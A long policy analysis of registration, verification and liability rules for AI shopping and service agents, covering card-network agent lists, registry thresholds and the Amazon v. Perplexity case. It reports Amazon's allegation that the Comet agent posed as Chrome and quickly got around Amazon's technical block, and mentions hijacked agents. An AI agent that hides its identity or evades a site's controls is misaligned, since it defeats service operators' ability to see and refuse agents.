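Visa promotes its protocol as a tool to reduce fraud and disputed charges, and Trulioo promises less fraud and more completed checkouts. In the documents where they make these claims, neither company provides measurements to support them or cites an independent test of how much fraud the checks prevent or how many legitimate agents they block.

Several published figures on fraud and AI shopping do not measure how well know-your-agent checks work. Mastercard's estimate that it prevented $172 million in fraud concerns a separate product that detects thieves testing stolen card numbers. Visa's figure of $40 billion in prevented fraud covers the year to September 2023, two years before the protocol existed. On 5 November 2026 Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 AI models attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who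 hadn't stated all her requirements. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and even the best failed nearly 18%. The benchmark tests how well agents shop, not whether their identity can be verified.

A low fraud rate among registered agents wouldn't show that know-your-agent checks reduce fraud. Thieves can avoid registration by using an ordinary browser, so registered agents would look safe even if total fraud stayed the same. A better test would turn the checks on for a random half of a group of similar shops and compare total fraud losses between the two halves, including losses from visitors who look human.

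Wrongful refusals would have to be counted separately, because a card network has records of the purchases it declines but not of legitimate agents that never applied to register or that a shop blocked on arrival. To find such cases, researchers could send their own agents, some registered and some not, to the same shops with the same shopping list, much as Chen and colleagues did with page readers.

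### How these lists differ from a public register

An agent gets onto a card network's list by contract, whereas the AI AGENT Act would let a provider register by declaring that it meets the FTC's terms. When Visa launched its protocol, it gave VentureBeat no details of its criteria for approving agents and did not say whether it charges a fee. It also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes.

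Removal of agents is also private. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can verify an approved agent, but not why Visa would remove one or how the provider could object. Visa's contracts presumably cover this, but that does little for a customer who relies on an agent that can suddenly no longer pay. Under the US bill, a provider excluded over security would at least get reasons and an appeal.

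Private lists have advantages. A network can stop an agent's payments within hours, without a hearing, while a public agency that found the same problem might need months. The network also has a commercial reason to act, because fraud makes cards less attractive. Removal from the list is itself a sanction, since the agent loses its tokens, whereas the EU database only records products and other bodies handle enforcement.

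These services cover only some payments, however. According to Mastercard's documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, "only registered agents can transact". That can be true of agents paying with Mastercard's special tokens, but an unregistered agent can still type an ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout page if its user gives it the number. Agents also don't need a token to spam forums or break into routers.

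Trulioo's passport could in principle cover agents that don't buy anything, but for now Trulioo accepts registrations only from organisations whose company domains it has enabled. Someone who runs free software at home can't apply. Chan and colleagues wanted free, automatic IDs to fill this gap.

### A few companies deciding which agents may trade

When Visa launched its protocol, VentureBeat warned that if shops start admitting only approved agents, whoever approves them will control access to online commerce. Visa might favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to block competitors' agents or politically controversial ones. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the same shift in payments between businesses, where the most valuable position is moving to those who decide what software may do.

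The companies answer that their systems are open. Visa built its protocol on public web standards, published sample code, and committed to working with the IETF and other standards bodies. Forestell says Visa's protocol can coexist with those of other companies. Mastercard says its framework is compatible with other agent protocols, and it invites comments from the industry.

An open protocol lets anyone write software that signs requests in the right format, but it doesn't give them a place in Visa's directory, and the shop's check fails without one. A start-up needs to know why Visa might refuse it and who could overrule the decision, and a public specification doesn't cover either question.

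Competition between networks offers some protection. A start-up that Visa rejects can apply to Mastercard, and American Express is also building on Web Bot Auth. Shops can also admit agents that no network has approved. But a shopper whose only card is a Visa gains nothing from Mastercard's approval, and a small shop that uses Cloudflare's ready-made rule may never consider an agent that isn't on the lists.

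The networks also have a conflict of interest when they vet agents. They earn money on card payments, so they have much more reason to admit an agent that helps people buy more with cards than one that looks for the cheapest way to pay and often chooses a bank transfer. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 58% of merchants expected agents to choose payment methods by comparing rewards, fees and costs. An agent that did this well for its user could reduce the network's revenue.

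The networks would reduce the danger, and still keep control of the lists, if they published their criteria, gave reasons for each refusal and let an outside body hear appeals. These safeguards would become essential if regulators made know-your-agent checks compulsory, because a company could then keep an agent out of most online trade by refusing to approve it.

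## Which agents would have to register and what the record would contain

A compulsory registration law has to define in advance who must file, in terms that operators can apply to themselves, whereas a card network can decide case by case which agents to admit. Lawmakers could base the requirement on an agent's capability, its autonomy, the actions it takes, the sector it works in, the number of people who use it or the platforms it enters.

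Three invented examples help to compare these rules.

- A hobbyist runs a free shopping agent at home on a model she downloaded. It buys groceries from a large marketplace with her card, and nobody else uses it.
- A company offers an assistant to ten million people. It shops, books travel, answers email and fills in forms.
- An AI laboratory runs 1,200 copies of an unreleased model on research and security tests inside its own network. The number is realistic. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack counted more than 1,200 OpenAI agents on one unsanctioned message board.

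### Capability

New York's law on frontier developers comes closest to a capability threshold, but it registers companies rather than agents and uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

The best-known direct measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By November, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

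At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, since 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10. Suppose a legislature set the threshold at 27 hours to cover only the best models, then gave a regulator a year to write the rules. By the time the rules applied, the best models would have reached about 270 hours. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the hobbyist would probably cross the threshold too by downloading an update.

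A time horizon also measures a model, mostly on software tasks, and doesn't show whether an agent built on that model can spend money or only summarise documents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the whole agent on five levels and separates what it can do from what its owner should allow. A market-forecasting agent that uses only a statistical model of past prices is at the first level. If it also weighs market sentiment and reasons about the company's internal knowledge, it moves to the second. Systems at the second level "may qualify" as AI agents, while those at the third clearly do. A company could sensibly sort its own software this way, but a small firm would struggle to tell which side of the line between those two levels its software was on.

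### Autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 1, the hobbyist would choose the groceries and have the agent fill in the order. At level 4, the agent would shop alone and contact her only when it was stuck or needed approval for something important. At level 5, she could only watch the agent or switch it off.

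None of the registers described so far uses this scale to decide who must file. The closest to an autonomy threshold is the definition in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which covers any AI system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each action.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. But a carmaker largely settles what a car can do before selling it, whereas an agent's user can often change its autonomy with one setting. Staufer and colleagues place Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, anywhere from level 1 to level 4. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than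 40%. If registration depended on whether the user approves each action, an experienced user's agent would need to be registered on some days and not on others.

A registration threshold based on running time would work no better. In January 2026, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran for more than about 45 minutes. Anthropic concludes that a model's autonomy also depends on the user and the product.

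Researchers also disagree about which agents are at the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of published criteria, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues had already put Perplexity's browser agent Comet at levels 4 to 5.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that could settle such disputes. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a little more help each time, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An outside body could then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate.

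This procedure could assign the wrong level for a register's purposes. An agent that never consults its user and gets half its purchases wrong would fail the unaided round and receive a lower level or none, even though it runs unsupervised and is more dangerous than a competent agent. The certificate would also lapse whenever the developer changed the agent's tools or surroundings, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates.

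If the law set the threshold at level 4 or 5, developers would have a reason to add approval buttons just to stay below it. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have lost interest will approve whatever they are shown, and Anthropic warns that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Capability and autonomy scores are therefore not ready to be used for deciding which agents must register. The record could still usefully include an agent's autonomy level if providers had to state the highest level their settings allow, since they know and control that limit.

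### Actions, sectors, users and platforms

A threshold based on actions is easier to apply. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for agents that take "significant" actions. A law would have to list these actions, which might include making payments, signing contracts, filing official documents and changing other people's data. An operator can check whether an agent is able to do most of these things by looking at which accounts and passwords it has.

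The company that supplies the underlying model often can't check whether an agent's actions are carried out. Anthropic could see Claude ordering financial trades for its business customers but could not tell whether anyone executed them. The duty to register should therefore fall on whoever connects the agent to the bank account. A short list of actions that require registration would probably exempt most agent work, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible and that nearly half of all the actions were software engineering. But the list would miss an agent that only reads medical records and passes them to the wrong person. It could also be hard to apply to an agent with a web browser, which can do almost anything its user's logins permit.

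Sector thresholds, which the EU uses and China plans to use, depend on the purpose the provider declares. They work for a recruitment tool but work badly for a general assistant, because people use it for tasks in many sectors.

None of the schemes counts an agent's users, and the AI AGENT Act's threshold of 50 million applies to a platform's customers. Counting users would be simple for a company with user accounts but nearly impossible for free software that people copy. The count would also be a poor measure of the harm an agent could do to people who don't use it, because one person running a thousand copies can spam as many forums as a popular product.

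The AI AGENT Act's test is whether an agent enters a platform. This is the easiest test to measure, because the platform can see who uses its special interface, but it does not cover agents that work through the user's own browser or those that never visit a large platform.

The table applies one concrete version of each threshold to the three examples.

| Threshold | Hobbyist's shopping agent | Assistant with ten million users | Laboratory's research agents |
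|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: 27-hour time horizon | Not yet, but probably within a year | Yes, if it runs on one of the best models | Yes |
| Autonomy: acts without approval of each step | Yes, when she turns approvals off | In some modes | Yes |
| Action: can pay, sign contracts or file documents | Yes | Yes | No, unless the laboratory gives them such accounts |
| Sector: the EU's high-risk uses | No | Not until somebody uses it for hiring, for example | No |
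| Users: more than one million | No | Yes | No |
| Platform: uses a large platform's agent interface | Yes | Yes | No |

Nearly all of the six rules cover the commercial assistant. Only two cover the laboratory's agents, and those two use the criteria that are hardest to measure. A single threshold would therefore either leave out the laboratory's agents or require a test that nobody can yet apply reliably.

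Two separate rules would work better. For agents that act on the outside world, registration could depend on what they do. Developers that train the largest models could be required to report how they use agents internally, whether or not they have released the model. New York's threshold of computing power and revenue could identify these developers, although the law doesn't require them to list their agents.

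### Three entries or forty million

The number of entries depends even more on the unit of registration than on the threshold. Suppose the company behind the assistant has three agent products, and the assistant's ten million users each start two tasks a day, each of which runs as a new instance. Registering the provider takes one entry and registering its products takes three. Registering the assistant's instances would take

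10,000,000 × 2 = 20,000,000 entries a day.

Agents can also start others. Arbel and colleagues cite a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If one task in a hundred used that many, they would add

20,000,000 × 1% × 100 = 20,000,000 entries.

The total would be 40 million a day, or 14.6 billion a year. The laboratory would have one entry as a provider, one for its model and 1,200 for the instances in a single evaluation. The hobbyist, with two shopping trips a day, would need one entry as a provider, one for her agent and 730 a year for its instances.

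| Unit | Hobbyist | Assistant's company | Laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Instance, first day | 2 | 40,000,000 | 1,200 | 40,001,202 |

A computer could store that many entries, but some companies couldn't supply them. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same agent session, so it couldn't count those customers' instances, let alone register them.

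A register of products would also have to define "product". Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and gave each one entry, but 13 of them are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. If such a platform had 20,000 business customers with five agents each, a register of finished agents would need 100,000 entries for it instead of one. Those agents could be very different, since one might only sort support tickets while another issued refunds.

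A two-layer register, like China's generative AI filings, would stay manageable if businesses had to file only when they gave an agent the power to take a listed action. Operators could keep instance identifiers in their own logs, and investigators could use the product's entry in the register to find them.

### What each scheme would record

The schemes differ as much in what their records contain as in their thresholds for registration. A dash in the table means that the descriptions of the scheme discussed so far don't include that field.

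| Field | Chan and colleagues' IDs | Hadfield and colleagues' profile | Werbach's register | Arbel and colleagues' A-corp registry | Estonia's agent code | EU database | China's planned platform and codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | People and companies behind the agent | Principal, held in escrow | Operator | Owner | Owner | Provider | Developer |
| Contact | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
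| Model and version | Link to documentation | Models used | – | – | – | Product name and reference | – |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | Data access | Optional | Scope of delegation | – | – |
| Tools | Possible | Other components | – | – | – | – | Interface protocols |
| Evaluations | Test results | – | – | – | – | Summaries for public bodies' uses | Compliance certificates |
| Incidents | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
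| Insurance | – | – | Bond, top tier only | – | – | – | – |
| Keys | Signed ID | – | – | Public keys | Not settled | – | Credentials |
| Revocation status | – | – | – | – | End date of delegation | Withdrawal or recall | Suspension or revocation |

The table omits the AI AGENT Act because the registration clause in the June draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office lists no fields and leaves the terms to the FTC.

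Every scheme in the table would identify someone responsible, but only some would let a victim trace the person who sent the agent. Only Chan and colleagues' proposal would include past incidents, which a bank deciding whether to admit an agent would probably want to see first. Contact details are nearly as rare, though they may be the easiest useful field to provide. A website owner whose server is failing under an agent's requests needs them to reach someone who can stop it quickly.

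### What developers already disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues shows how much of this a register could copy from public sources. The researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each could carry out complex tasks with limited supervision, was open to the public, and was either popular or made by a significant company. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, using only public information and corrections from the developers. The index describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

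They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these gaps, 135 were among the 240 fields on safety matters such as testing, containment and known incidents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one of the eight each.

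The researchers gave each of the 30 companies four weeks to correct its entry, but only four provided substantive comments. The researchers suggest that voluntary reporting may not be enough.

For well-known products, a compulsory register would add little if it required only the provider's name and a description, but more if it also required test results and incidents. For less prominent agents, even the provider's name would be new information, and the index can't show how much their developers disclose. The index covers only public products, so it would leave out the hobbyist's copy and the laboratory's agents.

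### Fields that go out of date

The model an agent uses can change every few weeks, while its provider's legal name may stay the same for years. Nine of the 30 agents in the index have no single model to record, because they let users choose among models from different companies.

A list of tools is just as hard to maintain. Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools and data. The provider's list can become outdated within a day if a user connects her calendar and then her bank.

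Test results can be more misleading than a blank entry if they describe a version of the agent that is no longer in use. Each result should include its date and the version tested, and a service should be able to see immediately whether the agent has changed since. An insurance entry needs an expiry date for the same reason.

Revocation is the most urgent information to keep current, because a hijacked agent can go on spending for an hour if its revocation arrives an hour late. An outdated description of a model is less urgent, though it may mislead a researcher. The central register should hold the facts that change slowly and link to a live source for keys, permissions and revocation. This makes the register dependent on operators' servers, so a service would also need a rule for when the link fails, such as refusing payments but allowing ordinary browsing.

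### Who should see what

A registry can publish a company's name, its product and a contact for complaints. The same fields would reveal a hobbyist's name and perhaps her home address, and show that software has access to her payment card. Her entry should instead show a forwarding address, and her identity should be available only through due process, as Hadfield and colleagues propose.

Letting others read an agent's permissions can cost its principal money. If a seller can see that an agent may spend up to $300, it has no reason to offer a price of $220. A fraudster could keep fake invoices just below the limit for automatic payment. A service needs to know only whether a particular purchase is allowed, so it should be able to ask about that purchase and receive a yes or no. Repeated questions would also have to be limited, or a seller could find the agent's spending limit by trying one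 price after another.

Public keys are meant to be public, but tool lists, detailed test results and unfixed weaknesses are more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to choose which agents to attack and how. For this reason, Staufer and colleagues included in their index only weaknesses that others had already reported. A public register could give the date of a test, the tester and a short result, and reserve the details for regulators and accredited researchers. Incidents could become public once the provider had fixed the cause or a deadline had passed, so that a provider could not keep an incident secret by never fixing it.

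### Small and self-hosted operators

The time it takes to fill in a form hardly depends on how many people use the agent. If registration takes four hours a year, a company with ten million users spends about a thousandth of a second per user, while a hobbyist spends four hours on an agent that may save her less time than that. If she also had to renew a certificate whenever she added a tool, she would probably give up or stop reporting.

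Exempting a hobbyist from registration does little harm as long as her agent only buys things for her. The marketplace has her account and her bank has her identity on file, so a victim or the police can already find her. The exemption is riskier if her agent posts on forums or emails strangers, who have no such record. It would also attract people with worse intentions, since anyone can claim to be a hobbyist.

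The exemption should therefore depend on what the agent does. It could cover a person who runs an agent for herself, spends her own money below a monthly limit and contacts only a few strangers. Free identifiers like those Chan and colleagues suggested would let websites enforce part of this, because each site could see how many messages arrived under one identifier. Fraudsters may ignore any rule, but that doesn't justify paperwork that would fall mainly on honest users.

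Seven of the 30 products in the index have open-source frameworks. A publisher of free software would struggle to register for everyone who runs it, because the publisher doesn't know who has copied the code or what they have changed. A volunteer might also stop publishing rather than be held responsible for what strangers do with the code.

Small companies are a harder case because a threshold of a million users would exempt a start-up with 3,000 customers, even if it held all their card details. Such a start-up should have to register, with a short entry that names the company, a contact and the actions its agent can take. Requiring extensive test results from every start-up would favour the large AI companies, which already published the most about safety of the companies in the index. A regulator could ask for test results later, once the agent handled more money or more people's data.

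Even a company that wants to comply may file an incomplete entry. *Law at the Speed of AI* says its authors believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A small firm that registers its one official agent might have five others on employees' laptops. Penalties for honest omissions should be light at first, or firms will prefer not to look for unapproved agents.

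None of these arguments justifies exempting the laboratory. It has lawyers and engineers who can fill in a form, and the public has no other way to learn about agents that never become products. Staufer and colleagues note that such systems are much more opaque than the ones they could study. A useful entry would give a contact who can stop the agents at any hour, the approximate number running, whether they can reach the internet, and when somebody last tested their containment. Most of the entry should go only to the regulator, since a public description of how an unreleased model connects to the outside would help anyone trying to steal or misuse it.

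## What services would have to check, and who bears the loss

Registering an agent affects a purchase only if the shop, hotel or bank checks the register. The law could let services decide whether to check, require them to check, or require them to admit every agent that passes. That choice also affects who pays when an agent passes every check and still does the wrong thing.

### From free choice to a duty to admit

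Most services are currently free to ignore an agent's identity. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a website to read a signature, and Hadfield and colleagues would let services disregard the agent profiles they propose. That is reasonable for a weather site, which loses nothing by serving an unknown visitor.

Services may generally also refuse unidentified agents, or all agents. United Airlines did so in November, and Amazon has spent a year in court defending a similar right.

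A duty to check would apply to risky transactions. Regulated finance already has something like it. Gong notes that software can't act as a counterparty there until an institution has opened an account and completed customer and money-laundering checks. Chan and colleagues suggested requiring banks to obtain IDs for large transactions by agents. Arbel and colleagues would extend checks to other important sectors. Their rules for A-corps would also give businesses their own reason to check, because anything an agent did without the company's digital certificate would not legally count as the company's act. A hotel that accepted an uncertified booking would have no contract to enforce, so it would check even without an inspector. This incentive works for contracts but not for accidents, because nobody asks for a certificate before an accident.

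The AI AGENT Act would go furthest and oblige the largest platforms to admit agents from registered providers, subject to security conditions.

### What the IMF note recommends

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an April 2026 note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asks regulators only to "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, under which financial bots would need verifiable identities linked to legal entities. The note is sometimes cited as official support for compulsory checks, and PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that it calls for regulators to make this move. Davidovic and Tourpe state that they don't propose prescriptive policy and that their views are not necessarily the IMF's. They take the idea from a World Economic Forum publication, apparently the article by the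 head of Socure, a company that sells identity checks.

In their note, Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what its user wants and picks a product, and it may choose differently if given the same request twice. In the second, ordinary rule-based software compares the proposed payment with the user's recorded permission, the bank's limits and the sanctions lists. The third moves the money, which is then hard to recover. Registry checks fit in the second layer, which should give the same answer every time even if the agent is erratic.

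Davidovic and Tourpe also want a human to approve high-risk or high-value payments. They concede that a payment waiting for approval can leave another account short of cash.

Agents are easiest to link to legal entities when they act for companies. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the 20-character codes that identify companies in financial markets, explores "Agent Mandate Credentials" that would prove an agent's identity, its authority and its relationship to an organisation. A supplier could use one to confirm which manufacturer a purchasing agent acts for. A private shopper has no such code, so her agent's credential would have to name the company that operates the agent. Her bank could then contact that company about a malfunction, but would still not know whether she wanted the payment.

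### Loosemore's three checks

Loosemore, whose briefing is from August 2026, sets out three checks for every consequential request.

1. Who sent this? The service verifies the operator's digital signature.
2. What did the person allow? The service confirms that the permission covers this exact action and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled.
3. Is it within the service's own limits? These include caps, a list of allowed actions and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

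If a check fails, the service refuses and gives a reason. If all three pass, it acts and sends a receipt to the person, who can then challenge what the agent did. A hijacked agent may well pass the first two checks, but the third can stop it.

Loosemore's rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry", which can work only at an entrance meant for agents. Many agents work inside the customer's ordinary session, and he warns that services can't count on detecting them. Services therefore couldn't reliably comply with a law that required them to identify every agent.

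A workable duty would require a service to check any credential an agent presents and to confirm certain actions with the customer, whether or not it suspected an agent was acting. European payment law already works roughly like the second requirement, and it applies whether a person or software filled the shopping basket. Since 2019, banks have generally had to authenticate online payments with two independent factors and tie the approval to the amount and the payee, with exceptions for small and low-risk payments.

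Loosemore doubts that the approach to payments will transfer easily to benefits, health or housing. A spending cap is of little use for a disability claim, and turning away an agent may also turn away someone who can't manage the form alone. Checks also wouldn't reduce the number of legitimate requests. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them, and the municipality would have had to answer them all even if it had verified every sender.

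### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case about unidentified agents concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the assistant by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon said it had told Perplexity in August that all agents in its store must act transparently.

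Amazon sued Perplexity in November. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that a Perplexity executive had denied that Comet was "agentic". Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, which both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon for shoppers. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

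On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. It held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

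McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

According to MLex (2026), Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms of entry. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

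Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on customers reaching Amazon through their own computers. As of that filing, no court had made a final decision on whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

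The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods.

A registry could have shown whether a visitor was Comet or Chrome, but Amazon also wants to be able to turn away agents that identify themselves honestly. Its spokesperson said that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Like United's ban, a right to refuse agents would mostly affect those that identify themselves, which weakens their incentive to do so.

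Amazon's motives are also mixed. Outside agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages, and Davidovic and Tourpe describe a "Buy for Me" feature that lets Amazon's own assistant buy from other companies' websites. A general right to refuse would let Amazon block competing agents as well as dangerous ones.

The ruling may also put customers at risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Amazon seems unlikely to sue people for buying from it, but it could close their accounts for breaking its terms.

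### The wrong $900 booking

A traveller who wants to stay in Portland, Maine, asks a registered agent to book two nights in "Portland" for no more than $1,000. The agent books a non-refundable room in Portland, Oregon, for $900, and she discovers the mistake when the receipt arrives that evening. The agent's signature is valid, its registration is current and the price is within her limit.

In the United States, a customer whose AI agent makes a purchase she didn't want would most likely bear the loss. The law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A customer who gave the agent her card and told it to book a hotel would struggle to show that it had no authority. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit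 did under a different statute, the purchase would be her own. A debit card would give her little more protection, because payments by someone she gave the card to generally count as authorised until she tells her bank otherwise.

She would also struggle to cancel the contract. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. That law lets individuals undo some mistakes they make with another party's automated system, such as typing 11 rooms instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. It doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the customer's own agent. Courts sometimes release a party from a one-sided mistake if the other party had reason to know of it, but a hotel in Oregon has no reason to suspect that a guest wanted a hotel in Maine. European consumers have a 14-day right to cancel online purchases, but it excludes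 hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

The only party left for her to pursue is the agent's provider. Her success would probably depend on the provider's terms of use and on how a court reads her ambiguous instruction. Davidovic and Tourpe find the division of liability between principals and agents unclear, and point out that current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from user negligence when an agent hallucinates and misdirects money.

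The agent terms that Amazon cited against Perplexity cover whether an agent may access its site and how it must behave there. If the hotel had similar terms, an agent that identified itself as one would comply with them but could still book a room in the wrong city.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record, which is meant to help in such disputes, comes closer to an answer. If the record contained only the word "Portland", it would support the hotel. If the agent had asked which Portland and recorded "Maine", the record would show that the agent was wrong. But a successful card dispute normally takes the money back from the merchant, so the hotel would pay for a mistake made by software it didn't choose. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend that payment networks introduce dispute rules that clearly assign liability for purchases by AI.

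Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility by level of control, for example between the wallet that pays and the mandate that authorises the payment, but says how to do this is unresolved. Under this approach, the wallet would not be responsible here, because it enforced the $1,000 limit correctly. Responsibility would fall on the provider, whose agent guessed when it could have asked, and perhaps partly on the traveller, who could have named the state.

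Lawmakers could create a safe harbour for any service that verified the signature, the registration and the permission. Card payments offer a precedent. When an online shop uses the card networks' authentication system and the cardholder's bank confirms the buyer, the cost of a later fraud claim generally moves from the shop to the bank. Under a similar rule for agents, the hotel would keep the $900. The traveller would still lose the money unless the law also made the provider pay, and a bond or insurance would help cover that payment.

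The protection should not cover a hotel that saw the word "Maine" and took the booking anyway. The protection could also require a short cancellation period. US airlines must already let customers who book at least a week ahead cancel without penalty, or hold a fare without paying, for 24 hours. The same rule for hotel bookings by agents would have solved the traveller's problem that evening, and the hotel would have lost one day in which to sell the room.

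| Rule | Who probably bears the $900 |
|---|---|
| Current US payment and contract rules | The traveller |
| Card dispute decided in her favour | The hotel, unless it can recover the money from the agent's provider |
| Safe harbour for services that checked | The traveller, or the provider if the law makes it liable |
| Safe harbour with 24-hour cancellation | Nobody, if the hotel resells the room |
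| AI AGENT Act | Not settled |

Davis Wright Tremaine uses almost the same case, a request for "a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The firm notes that the AI AGENT Act doesn't allocate such losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. That omission matters more in a law that makes platforms admit agents, because they can't avoid the risk by refusing them. A duty to admit agents should therefore come with a safe harbour for platforms that check them properly.

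### Better checks or more refusals

A service that has to pay for failed checks can avoid the cost by checking more carefully or by turning agents away. Which is cheaper depends on how the liability compares with the profit from the agents' business.

If the hotel earns $90 on a correct $900 booking and loses the full $900 on a wrong one, admitting agents pays as long as fewer than one booking in eleven goes wrong, because

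10 × $90 = $900.

Suppose the hotel also faced a $10,000 penalty for each bad booking that its checks missed. If one booking in a hundred were bad, the hundred would earn 99 × $90 = $8,910 and cost $10,900. The hotel would do better to refuse all agents, even though 99% of the bookings were fine.

Banks' experience with know-your-customer rules suggests that both effects are real. HSBC's 2012 agreement to pay $1.9 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls gave banks good reason to take the rules seriously. The next year, Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. In a 2018 report on banks near the US border with Mexico, the Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk, and that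 80% limited or did not offer accounts to customers they considered high-risk.

These figures don't show how many of the closures were unjustified, since some of those customers probably were laundering money. But the US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop whole categories of customers. A small money-transfer company earns a bank little and costs a lot to check. A shop might likewise refuse a hobbyist's shopping agent just because investigating it would cost more than the shop would earn from its grocery orders.

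Services may neglect identity checks that nobody enforces. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, and asked them to set up untraceable companies. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, yet 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the standards in the email did not improve compliance.

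Card fraud is a more encouraging example. In October 2015 the US card networks began charging losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side of a payment had not adopted chip technology. According to Visa, counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers had fallen by 76% by December 2018. The required step was clear, a merchant could buy a terminal once and be protected, and liability was limited to the fraud itself. Know-your-customer rules, by contrast, leave banks to judge which customers are suspicious, under the threat of penalties far larger than the profit on an account.

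Liability for agent checks should follow the chip-card model. A service would bear a loss only if it skipped a defined check that would have prevented it. Regulators should also count how often services refuse agents, because a service that turned everyone away would otherwise have a perfect record.

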